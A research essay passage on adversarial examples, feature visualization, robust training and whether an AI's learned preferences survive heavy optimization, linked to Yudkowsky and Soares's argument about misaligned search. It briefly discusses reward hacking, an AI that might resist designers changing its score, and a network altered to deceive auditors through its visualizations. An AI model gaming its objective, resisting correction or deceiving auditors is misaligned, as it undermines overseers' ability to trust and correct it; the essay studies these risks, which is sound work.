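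Even successful adversarial training covers only images close to ordinary ones. A shift of 0.01 in every pixel was enough to fool the linear unit from the first section, but its highest-scoring image, a black and white pattern, differs from mid-grey by 0.5 in every pixel, fifty times as much. Training against shifts of 0.01 includes nothing like that pattern. It may lower the pattern's score indirectly, but it includes no test of whether the score has fallen.

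Davis worries about this gap, arguing that a function that judges actions correctly on virtually all natural inputs isn't safe if an AI uses it to guide an enormous search through unnatural ones. Davis therefore considers brittle perception a problem for preferences too, because an AI can't reliably pursue the right thing without an accurate concept of it.

Adversarial training is also hard to apply to judgments about what is good. A commenter on the essay points out that it requires defining which changes an attacker may make and knowing the correct label for each changed input. With pictures, researchers assume that any image close enough to a photograph of a cat still shows a cat. They can't make the same assumption about plans, because, as another commenter argues, a tiny change to a business plan can sometimes make it fail. Developers could ask people to judge each altered plan, but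 that would be slow and expensive, and some plans might be adversarial examples for the people judging them.

Davis returned to the question in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026), which discusses the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character. Models trained on another model's ratings can outperform models trained on human ratings. Davis takes this to show that learned values can be robust enough for commercial use, since a superficial grasp of human values would be unlikely to produce that result. But even if Claude and people agree about what is good in the present world, their agreement gives little assurance about what Claude would find by searching hard for improvements. Davis sees little reason to think that human preferences would hold up under such a search either, and suggests that the problem may be running arbitrarily powerful searches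 at all, whoever judges the results.

### Whether the preference survives correction

In the test at the end of the previous section, an AI chooses again after learning what an optimized option is. The test checks whether the AI acts like a duck that leaves once it has recognized a decoy, or like people who keep choosing sucralose even though they know it isn't sugar. In the simple model of choice above, a correction replaces the system's probabilities with the truth, so any remaining appeal must come from its values.

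The correction can also remove only part of the optimized option's advantage. Suppose two ordinary options would each win half the time, and the optimized one wins 90% of the time before the correction and 60% after. Error then explains 30 of the 40 percentage points of its advantage.

Nobody can run this test on CaffeNet, because there is no way to tell it that an image it classifies as a loudspeaker doesn't show one. Retraining it on the correct label would change the network under study. Results from plain classifiers therefore don't favour either reading.

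An experimenter can run the test on a language model by explaining an option to it in words. The model may not absorb the explanation, so the experimenter should check whether it can predict what choosing the option would lead to. The model may also treat the explanation as a hint that it should choose differently. The experimenter can check for this by giving an equally suspicious-sounding explanation of an ordinary option. If the model abandons that option too, it is probably following the hint.

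A system can also keep making a choice after being corrected, even if the choice doesn't reflect what it values. Someone may know that a glass floor high above a street is safe and still refuse to walk on it, because the knowledge doesn't reach whatever produces the fear. Similarly, a learned response inside an AI might continue to influence its choices after the rest of the system has the facts. That response may not be a preference in the psychological sense, but anyone predicting the AI's behaviour would have to treat it much like one.

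### When the system has no other standard

The test assumes that a system can discover that it was wrong. The duck can, because it came for food and safety and the decoy provides neither. But suppose an AI ranks plans by a single learned score and has no other aim. If some bizarre plan gets the highest score, the AI could know every consequence of that plan and still rank it first, because it judges those consequences by the same score. The designers would call this a mistake because they meant the score to measure something else, but the AI has no other standard by which to recognize the mistake.

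A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* similarly says that a clever solution may seem brilliant to the AI but be reward hacking from the programmer's perspective, earning a high score in a way the programmer never intended. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* applies the point to moral disagreements. Davis wants Claude to help people overcome only the flaws they would recognize on reflection, not whatever an imperfect network represents as a flaw.

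This reply succeeds for an AI with a single score. If full information leaves the ranking unchanged, anyone who calls the top choice a misperception is saying only that the designers wanted something different. But the reply doesn't show that real systems are built this way, and even a classifier contains more than its final score.

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) altered photographs so that a network classified a dog, for example, as a car. The network's intermediate layers still mostly represented a dog, so the network contained information that its output was wrong. They used this to build a defence that combines the label predictions of several layers, with a rule that stops one very confident layer from deciding the result.

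The second opinion was also easy to fool. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained networks with this method on two standard collections of small photographs. Under the attacks that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had used, the networks classified about 62% of the images correctly in one collection and 48% in the other. Zhang and colleagues then optimized images against a version that averaged the layers' votes, and tried those images on the original. With some further refinements, accuracy fell to 11% and 14%. A second opinion inside a network can expose an error when an image was optimized without taking it into account, but an image can also be optimized to fool both opinions at once.

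A language model can judge an option by more standards than a classifier's layers provide. It can describe the option, predict its effects and compare them with what it was asked to do. These abilities came from overlapping training and may share some errors, so agreement among them doesn't prove that a choice is sound. But disagreement gives the model a reason to change its mind when someone explains what an option is. An AI that judged options by a single score would have no such reason, so its designers would have to change the score, and the AI might resist.

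## Whether feature visualizations show what a unit normally responds to

A gull chick pecks at a red rod partly because the rod is red, like the patch on a parent's bill, so the rod exaggerates something the chick responds to in the nest. A feature visualization may likewise exaggerate whatever makes a classifier unit respond to photographs. But the search that produces the image may instead have found a pattern that plays no part in the unit's response to any photograph, and that activates the unit only because the small effects of thousands of weights happen to add up.

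Exaggerations and by-products are both supernormal if they score above the natural maximum, and a system that searched for its own highest score could end up with either. An exaggeration keeps something of what the designers trained for, as CaffeNet's loudspeaker image did, but a by-product may not. One image can also be a mixture, like the rod, which combines a parent gull's red with white rings that no gull has.

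### How the search shapes the picture

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert compared ways to stop the search from producing static. They used GoogLeNet (Inception V1), as do most later studies of the method. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels removes the static, but it also discourages sharp edges. Randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step also helps. Static stops activating the unit when it moves by a few pixels, but a dog's snout still activates it, so the search favours the snout. Searching through a generator network gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which details come from the classifier and which from the generator.

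The way a computer encodes the image affects the result even without a penalty. It can store an image as pixels or as a sum of waves, some spanning the whole picture and others only a few pixels wide. Either encoding can represent any image, so the highest-scoring image is the same in both. But a search moves in small steps and rarely reaches that image, and a small step changes the picture differently in each encoding. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves to match their usual strength in photographs, where broad waves dominate, and the search then found smoother pictures.

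None of this can raise the highest possible score, so a recognizable visualization is usually the highest-scoring input of a kind people can make sense of, not the input the unit responds to most.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune obtained very different fooling images from the same network by changing how the images were encoded. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images and keeps those that the classifier labels most confidently. When it mutated individual pixels, the images looked like static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes had images with at least 99%. When it instead evolved small programs that draw regular patterns, the median reached about 88% after 5,000 generations. A simpler network for recognizing handwritten digits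 classified meaningless images of both kinds with 99.99% confidence.

Some of the regular patterns contain a recognizable feature of their class, such as yellow and black stripes for "school bus" or red stitching on white for "baseball". Many of the patterns repeat such a feature, and when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little. That resembles exaggeration, because more of a real cue gave a stronger response. The static images have no visible cue like this.

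Nguyen and colleagues then added the fooling images to the training data under a new label, retrained the networks and evolved new images. The ImageNet network's median confidence in fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The digit network kept giving high confidence to newly evolved images through 15 rounds of retraining. The ImageNet network may only have learned to recognize the style of the pattern-drawing programs, which would protect it from images in that style without improving what it had learned about school buses.

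### Networks altered to show the wrong picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, show that a unit's visualization and its response to photographs can come apart completely. They took Inception V1 and built a new output unit, A, that responds to photographs of feathers but whose visualization shows a donut. The construction uses the network's own donut unit D, its feather unit F, and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualization search. Two more units combine these, and A adds up the results:

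A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

k is a number larger than any response of D or F. Suppose k is 100, and a photograph of a feather gives D a value of 2 and F a value of 30. Since E is 1, the first term is max(0, 2 − 100) = 0 and the second is max(0, 30 + 100 − 100) = 30, so A responds exactly as F does. During a visualization search E is 0, so the second term is 0 and the first equals D, and the search moves towards an image of a donut.

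Geirhos and colleagues could manipulate a network's visualizations by adding a classifier, because visualizations don't look much like photographs at any stage of the search. The classifier distinguished the two with 99.49% accuracy, which also suggests that Nguyen and colleagues' retrained network could easily have learned a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer the visualization of some other unit, and in another version made units' visualizations show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

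A network's owner would have to build this circuit deliberately, perhaps to deceive an auditor, so it is weak evidence about ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues made another alteration that is more relevant, because it exploits a gap that ordinary networks already have. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, visualizations activated units far more strongly than any photograph did. They added a term to each unit that stays at zero up to about the highest activation photographs produced and grows quickly above it. All 512 units in a layer then had nearly the same visualization, but the network's accuracy on photographs did not change. On two further collections of photographs, the altered network gave the same answer as the original for every image.

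Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts from the claim that training determines a system's responses only on the training inputs. The altered ResNet-50 illustrates this by showing that two networks can respond identically to every photograph anyone has tried and still have completely different maximally activating images. It doesn't show that training alone would produce the altered version, since researchers added the extra terms by hand.

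The trick was harder on an adversarially trained network, where the gap between responses to visualizations and responses to photographs was smaller. For some units, a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the visualization, which would put the relative activation below 1. To alter these units too, Geirhos and colleagues had to let the added term start at the 99th percentile of responses to photographs, and accuracy dropped from 63.92% to 63.78%.

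### How visualizations pass through an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues also checked an ordinary Inception V1. If the visualization for "cat" exaggerates what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate the units for paws and whiskers in the earlier layers, as photographs of cats do. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each. For every layer, they ranked the layer's activations for each of two images and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They rescaled the agreement so that pairs of photographs from the same class average 1 and pairs from different classes average 0.

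Visualizations scored about 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the network's response to a picture optimized for "cat" resembled its response to a photograph of a cat no more than its response to a photograph of a pizza did. The scores rose only in the last third. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues also tested photographs of objects from outside ImageNet's classes, and in most layers the responses to two photographs of the same object were still far more similar than the responses to visualizations and photographs.

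This is the best evidence that visualizations are by-products, but the measure has a weakness. Any two photographs have a lot in common, such as large areas of even colour, which raises the level of agreement that counts as 0. Suppose the rankings for two photographs of different classes have a correlation of 0.30, and those for two photographs of cats 0.36. Features specific to cats then contribute 0.06. A synthetic picture with all the cat features, but with less of what photographs share, might get 0.06 from the cat features and 0.24 from the shared ones. Its correlation with a cat photograph would then be 0.30, which is 0 on the rescaled measure. So the layers as a whole clearly respond differently to visualizations than to photographs, but the units for paws and whiskers could still be active for both.

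### What a maximum reveals about a unit

Whatever the network, the image that activates a unit most contains little information about how the unit responds to other images. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. One unit's response is the brightness of the right pixel, and another's is 1 minus the brightness of the left pixel. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when the left pixel is black and the right one is white, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. Someone who sees only these two images can't tell the units apart, so they would have to make the same prediction for both. But on an all-white image the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0, so any such prediction will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

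Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose someone knows which images a unit responds to most and least, and how strongly it responds to each. If they always guess the midpoint of those two responses, they are never wrong by more than half the range. No other way of predicting responses from this information can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for every unit there is another with the same extreme images and values on which the method's worst error is at least half the range. No method is guaranteed to tell even whether the response to a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

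Extra assumptions about the unit help little. The bound stays the same if the response can only rise, or only fall, as pixels get brighter. If the response is a convex function of the pixels, the bound drops only to a quarter of the range. The extremes fully determine the unit's response only if it is constant or a straight-line function of a single number. If the response changes slowly between similar images, the extremes may show which of them a new response is closer to.

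These are worst cases. For most units that training produces, the most activating image might be a good guide, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often it is. They found a preliminary hint that simpler units are easier to interpret. To gauge simplicity, they started a search from a photograph for each of 84 units and measured how sharply its path turned in the first steps. People had predicted the responses of units with straighter paths somewhat better, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning and people's scores.

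### Whether people can predict a unit's response

Experiments with people can test whether visualizations show what a unit normally responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit of Inception V1 and nine that activated it least. Participants then picked which of two new photographs strongly activated the unit. Ten participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were visualizations made by Olah and colleagues' method, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 92% of the time, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster, when the examples were photographs.

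A further 23 participants scored 72% with visualizations, worse than the earlier participants, and 91% with photographs, about the same as before. With only one strongly activating example, scores were about 65% for visualizations and 73% for photographs. Familiarity with neural networks made no significant difference. Results were also similar for units picked at random and units picked for their especially clear visualizations, so the published examples had not been misleadingly good.

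Participants scored well above 50% with visualizations and close to 50% with no examples, so the visualizations are not pure by-products and contain something that also matters in photographs. But the task was easy, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range. It also favoured photographs as examples, since participants then only had to match photographs to photographs. Borowski and colleagues consider this fair, because an explanation is usually meant to predict how a network treats ordinary inputs.

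Supporters of visualization have also claimed that it can isolate what a unit responds to. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always show the rest of the face, so they can't reveal which of the two a unit responds to, whereas an optimized image should contain only what raises the response. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by showing participants two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part, and asking which activated the unit more. They were right 60% of the time with no examples, 67% with visualizations, and between 66% and 67% with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture. Always choosing the version in which the main object stayed uncovered would have been right 63% of the time.

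The visualizations therefore gave no measurable advantage in finding the cause of a response. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the reason, since two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the other participants. A square patch is a crude tool, though, because it often covers several features at once. The results also depend as much on how well people interpret the images as on the units. An image could exaggerate exactly what a unit detects and still be hard to recognize, just as someone who hasn't watched gull chicks would find it hard to recognize the red rod as an exaggerated bill.

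### Searches that find natural-looking images

Critics of visualization mostly studied one search method, and another might produce pictures closer to photographs. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, searched for images that fit a written description according to CLIP, a family of networks trained to match pictures with captions but not to generate pictures. CLIP turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the score for fit measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

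Fort and Whitaker built each image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture to a full 224-by-224 grid, and adjusted all the layers at once. Each value in a coarse layer changes a whole block of the picture, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients of that block's pixels. If the gradients in a block of 784 pixels are equal in size, their sum is 784 times a single pixel's gradient when they all have the same sign, but typically only about 28 times when their signs are random. The coarse layers therefore respond strongly to changes that brighten or darken an area evenly, and only weakly to the fine-grained patterns that fool networks.

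When Fort and Whitaker changed pixels directly, they got the usual noise-like patterns. Random shifts, added noise and the combined scores of three CLIP networks gave the image some structure. When they added the layers of different resolutions, the search produced recognizable scenes, such as an erupting volcano in Iceland, after 100 steps. Fort and Whitaker suggest that adversarial patterns may result from searches that ignore the structure of natural images rather than from a basic limit of the networks.

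Fort and Whitaker's pictures show that CLIP contains a good deal of knowledge about how volcanoes look, but not that its strongest input looks like a volcano. They note that a search over raw pixels can match its target almost perfectly with an image that looks like noise, and they report no comparison with the scores of real photographs. They also had to steer the search by hand, adding a term to discourage text because CLIP otherwise tended to give higher scores to pictures with the words of the description written in them. Some CLIP networks made particularly poor pictures, for no obvious reason.

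It is hard to say whether an optimized image of a volcano is correct, because there is no fact about how a maximally volcano-like picture should look. But a laboratory can test an optimized protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and networks trained on known proteins can predict the shape from the sequence. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021), Ivan Anishchenko and colleagues started from random sequences for which such a network predicted no definite shape. They mutated the sequences repeatedly, keeping mostly the changes that made the predicted shape more definite, and ended with proteins unlike any known natural ones.

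They then had bacteria make 129 of these proteins. Of those, 27 gave well-behaved samples whose optical measurements were consistent with the predicted shapes. The researchers determined the structures of three in detail, and all three closely matched the predictions. So a search against a trained network, far from its training data, found some proteins that do fold as predicted. About a fifth of the proteins succeeded, so many of the network's confident predictions may have been wrong, though a protein can also fail in the laboratory for reasons unrelated to its predicted shape.

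Later work suggests that a single optimized protein can be partly real and partly a by-product of the search. In *Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (2022), Justas Dauparas and colleagues report that proteins designed by a search against AlphaFold, a more accurate predictor, were mostly insoluble. When another network wrote new sequences for the same predicted shapes, most of the resulting proteins were soluble. The shapes were sound, but the search had apparently produced sequence details that fit AlphaFold's predictions and not the actual chemistry.

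### Whether a neuron has one main job

A visualization can show what a unit normally responds to only if the unit responds to one kind of thing. For years many researchers thought most neurons don't do this. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Its example was a neuron in Inception V1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

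*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread such cases. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, earlier helped to develop ways of probing individual neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If he is right, the photographs that activate the neuron most are misleading here, and an image that isolated the V would be a better guide, which is the advantage Olah and colleagues had hoped for.

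Cammarata attributes the difficulty of interpreting neurons in Inception V1's late layers to the network's design and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where he had earlier found almost none. The experiments above by Borowski, Zimmermann and Geirhos and their colleagues all relied mainly on Inception V1, so people might predict more accurately how units respond in a better-designed network. The choice of network matters less for the comparison of layers, because Geirhos and colleagues optimized images for class scores, whose function is known.

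Other work extends the claim to language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the artificial features that researchers had extracted to replace them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, report that most neurons have a single role, which can be described briefly and helps predict when they fire.

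A neuron's effect can be simpler than the list of inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. The paper also reports that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Feature visualization searches only for what activates a neuron, so it could make a neuron like this one appear to have no single role even though its effect is consistent.

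The critics doubt that this amounts to understanding. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. To keep its predictions almost unchanged, that model needed about 7.8% of the neurons in the parts it selected for each token (a word or piece of a word). In 23 other tests across model families, larger models generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

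In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises the criticism most relevant to optimized inputs, questioning how far the descriptions hold beyond the prompts used to test them. A neuron can have one clear job on all ordinary text and still respond most to something unrelated, as Geirhos and colleagues' altered units did with photographs. The 2026 findings make the phrase "what a unit normally responds to" more meaningful, but they don't establish that the input a unit responds to most is a stronger version of its normal inputs.

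### What would settle the question

A good start would be to borrow Ross-Smith's method of adding the rod's features to an ordinary head one at a time. A researcher could copy one pattern from a visualization into photographs to which the unit responds weakly, and remove similar patterns from photographs to which it responds strongly. If the visualization exaggerates what the unit normally responds to, adding the pattern should raise the response and removing it should lower it. If the pattern raises the response only in combination with the rest of the synthetic image, it is probably a by-product.

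The penalty needs a similar test. Published visualizations usually use one penalty setting, so they don't show at which setting the unit's response passes the natural maximum. A researcher could lower λ from a high value to zero, record the relative activation at each step, and ask people who don't know the unit what they see in each picture. A relative activation of 1.5 in a picture that people still recognize as a loudspeaker would point to exaggeration. If the response passed the natural maximum only after the picture had turned into static, the supernormal part of the response would be a by-product.

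Finally, researchers could trace the additional response to the units in earlier layers that feed the chosen one. Geirhos and colleagues compared whole layers, including many units that hardly affect the class score. Weighting each unit by its contribution to the score would show whether the "cat" visualization gets its high value from the units for paws and whiskers or from units that barely respond to photographs of cats. The answer may well differ from unit to unit, and between networks with and without adversarial training.

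## Whether adversarial examples use real features, and whether robust training removes them

When a network labels an altered photograph of a cat as a deer, people still see a cat, but the altered pixels may contain a faint pattern, invisible to people, that really is more common in photographs of deer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training leaves a system with whatever happened to predict success, however foreign to its designers, and a network that relied on such patterns would be an example. If the network isn't responding to a real pattern, the view that only perception is brittle explains the error better, and better training should make these errors less common.

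### Training a network on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the patterns are genuine. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful but non-robust if

average of y·f(x) > 0, but average of [ min y·f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ ] < 0

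The first condition means that the feature points to the right label on ordinary images, and the second means that an attacker can make it point away from that label with only small changes to the image.

To test whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. They altered each training photograph slightly until this network assigned it to the next class on the list, so that cats became "deer" and dogs became "frogs". The changes averaged about two of a screen's 256 brightness levels.
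3. They relabelled each altered photograph with its new class. To a person, every label in the resulting collection is wrong.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on this collection alone.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The new network classified 43.7% of the photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. A second version used a wrong class chosen at random for each photograph, and the new network reached 63.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the new network reached 64.4% in the first version and 87.9% in the second.

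The first version is stronger evidence because everything visible in the training images pointed to the wrong answer. A network that learned what cats look like would have labeled real cats as deer and scored close to zero. Only the slight alterations that made a classifier label cats as deer could have taught the network to recognize real deer.

The first network might instead have answered "deer" in response to a pattern that had nothing to do with deer. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains that the new network would then have learned this pattern, since it always came with the label "deer". But learning it would not have helped on the test, because real photographs of deer wouldn't contain it.

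The random version has another possible explanation. Suppose a visible feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. The random labels are unrelated to the feature at first, but the shifts create a weak correlation that a network could learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimates that visible features of this kind can account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. The shifts can't explain the version with rotated labels, because a dog labelled "cat" moves only from −1 to −0.9, and a network that relied on the visible feature would learn to classify dogs as cats.

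Adversarial examples also tend to transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network often fools others, including networks with a different design. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that this would be strange if the examples were bugs, because different hastily written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. Features easily explain transfer, since any network trained on the same photographs can find the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the relabelled photographs, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

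### Errors that belong to one network

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran (2019) replied that some adversarial examples are bugs that don't use real features. Nakkiran altered images to fool one network, but ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still classified them correctly. If the alteration had added a real feature of the wrong class, such as deer, it should have fooled the others too.

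These examples fooled their target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Examples made in the usual way fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new kind of example, the resulting network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. It gave 75.9% of them the next class on the list, so it had learned to recognize what the images visibly showed but to label it wrongly.

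Even the usual kind of adversarial example did worse here than in the original study. The network trained on it classified 23.7% of ordinary photographs correctly and assigned 40.4% to the next class, so it relied more on the visible content than on the hidden patterns. With a different limit on the size of the changes, it classified 33.2% correctly and assigned 27.3% to the next class. Which kind of feature a network relies on more seems to depend on details of the attack.

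Nakkiran also built a problem that has no non-robust features by any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple rule could withstand changes of 0.9 in every pixel. A network trained until it had memorized nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to give different answers to very similar images.

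Errors can also arise without wrong labels. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to distinguish points on two high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million test points. Yet its learned boundary was wrong along most directions, so a search could still find points it misclassified.

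Engstrom and colleagues accept that bugs exist. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features cause part of the problem, so fixing the bugs would not end it. They also note that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network trained on them learned nothing, as one would expect if transfer comes from shared features.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how common each kind is by testing each adversarial example on four other networks of the same design. It counted an example as a bug if the four networks' combined answer hardly changed. With changes of up to 3/255 per pixel, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network moved that answer by less than a tenth of the typical distance between two classes. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual limit in tests on CIFAR-10. Bugs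 need smaller changes, but attacks allowed up to 8/255 almost always use features. The measure assumes that a pattern shared by four networks of one design comes from the photographs, not the design.

Crawford and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples still fool a network after random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes. About 86% of the examples made to fool only one network went back to their correct class, while 95% of those made in the usual way kept the wrong one. This matters for the comparison with a decoy, since a duck can circle the pond and look again. A second look corrects most errors caused by bugs, but it rarely helps when the error comes from a pattern the network learned to rely on.

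### Whether the patterns are good for anything else

A pattern can predict a photograph's label while carrying little information about the animal shown. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a real feature should help with more than one kind of learning. They added non-robust features from other classes' photographs to each photograph, then trained networks on the resulting images in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, a network learned to match two altered views of the same picture, fill in hidden parts of a picture, or remove noise from it. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned.

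Each ratio here is a method's accuracy on one type of feature divided by its accuracy on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, non-robust features had a ratio of 0.645 under training with labels but only 0.074 under training to match views. Adversarial examples similarly transferred well between designs trained with labels but poorly between training methods.

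Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network associates it with a class. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because a planted mark doesn't occur in ordinary photographs. Non-robust features do, since the network trained on wrongly labelled images recognized ordinary photographs. They are therefore real in the sense that they help predict labels, though they may carry little other information about what is in the picture.

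That is roughly how Yudkowsky and Soares describe sweetness as a guide to nutrition. The experiments support the first two steps of their argument, that training constrains a system only on its training data and that different internal rules can fit that data equally well. They do not show whether a system would ever seek out such a pattern. Li and colleagues' result also suggests that the effect depends heavily on having a single objective. A system trained in several ways might rely less on any one method's shortcuts. Li and colleagues propose adversarial training across several methods but did not test it.

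### What adversarial training does to the strongest input

If non-robust features help a network predict labels, ordinary training does not discourage the network from using them, but adversarial training does, because it minimizes the network's error after the worst allowed change to each image.

Nobody can find that worst change exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 starts from a small random change and takes ten steps. Each step moves every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the error, then limits the pixel's total change from its original value to 8/255. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), this makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

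A linear example shows how the new objective changes what a network uses. Suppose a classifier must tell dogs from cats in images of 10,000 pixels. In one square patch of 100 pixels, dogs are on average 0.05 brighter than mid-grey and cats 0.05 darker. Each of the other 9,900 pixels has an average only 0.005 away from mid-grey, some brighter for dogs and others darker, in no visible pattern. Every pixel varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The classifier multiplies each pixel's difference from mid-grey by a weight between −1 and 1, adds up the results, and answers "dog" if the total is positive.

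Training that maximizes the average score for the right answer sets every weight to 1 or −1. The patch then contributes an average of 100 × 0.05 = 5 and the faint pixels 9,900 × 0.005 = 49.5. The total averages 54.5 with a standard deviation of 20, so the classifier is right about 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01 can lower the total by 100, which reduces accuracy to about 1%.

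Adversarial training subtracts the attacker's 0.01 from each pixel in advance. A faint pixel that contributes 0.005 now does more harm than good, so its weight goes to 0. The pixels in the patch are still worth using. The resulting classifier is right 99.4% of the time on ordinary images and 97.7% of the time under attack. It loses a little accuracy because the faint pixels did contain information.

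The two classifiers also have different strongest inputs. The first classifier's strongest input has only fully black or fully white pixels and looks like noise apart from the patch. It scores 5,000, while the best of a million or so ordinary dogs would score about 155, so its relative activation is about 32. The second classifier's score depends only on the patch. An image with a pure white patch scores 50 and the best ordinary dog scores about 15, so the relative activation is about 3.3. Robust training has made the strongest input recognizable and much less extreme, but it is still supernormal because no ordinary dog has a patch that white.

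Real networks show the same change. Li and colleagues started from random noise and altered it until a network's internal response matched its response to a chosen photograph. The result showed recognizable objects when the network was adversarially trained, but still looked like noise when the network was ordinary. Changes that fool robust networks can also alter what people see. Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for two classes whose images follow bell curves. After robust training, the direction in which a classifier's score rises fastest can lie closer to the line between the two classes' average images, so moving an image in that direction makes it look more like the other class.

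This is encouraging for people who think only perception is brittle. Gradient descent does not inevitably produce the strange maxima of ordinary networks, since changing the training objective removed much of the strangeness. Geirhos and colleagues' finding that visualizations exceed photographs by less in an adversarially trained network supports the same conclusion.

But what remains after robust training is closer to a supernormal stimulus in the biologists' sense. The white patch exaggerates a feature that really distinguishes dogs, just as the red rod exaggerated one that chicks respond to in the nest. Robust training seems to turn by-products into exaggerations, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a capable system to pursue exaggerations too. The improvement also depended on people telling the network which differences to ignore. Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as imposing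 a human preference about features, because the faint ones were just as legitimate for predicting the labels. Such a preference is easy to state for small changes to pictures, but not for plans.

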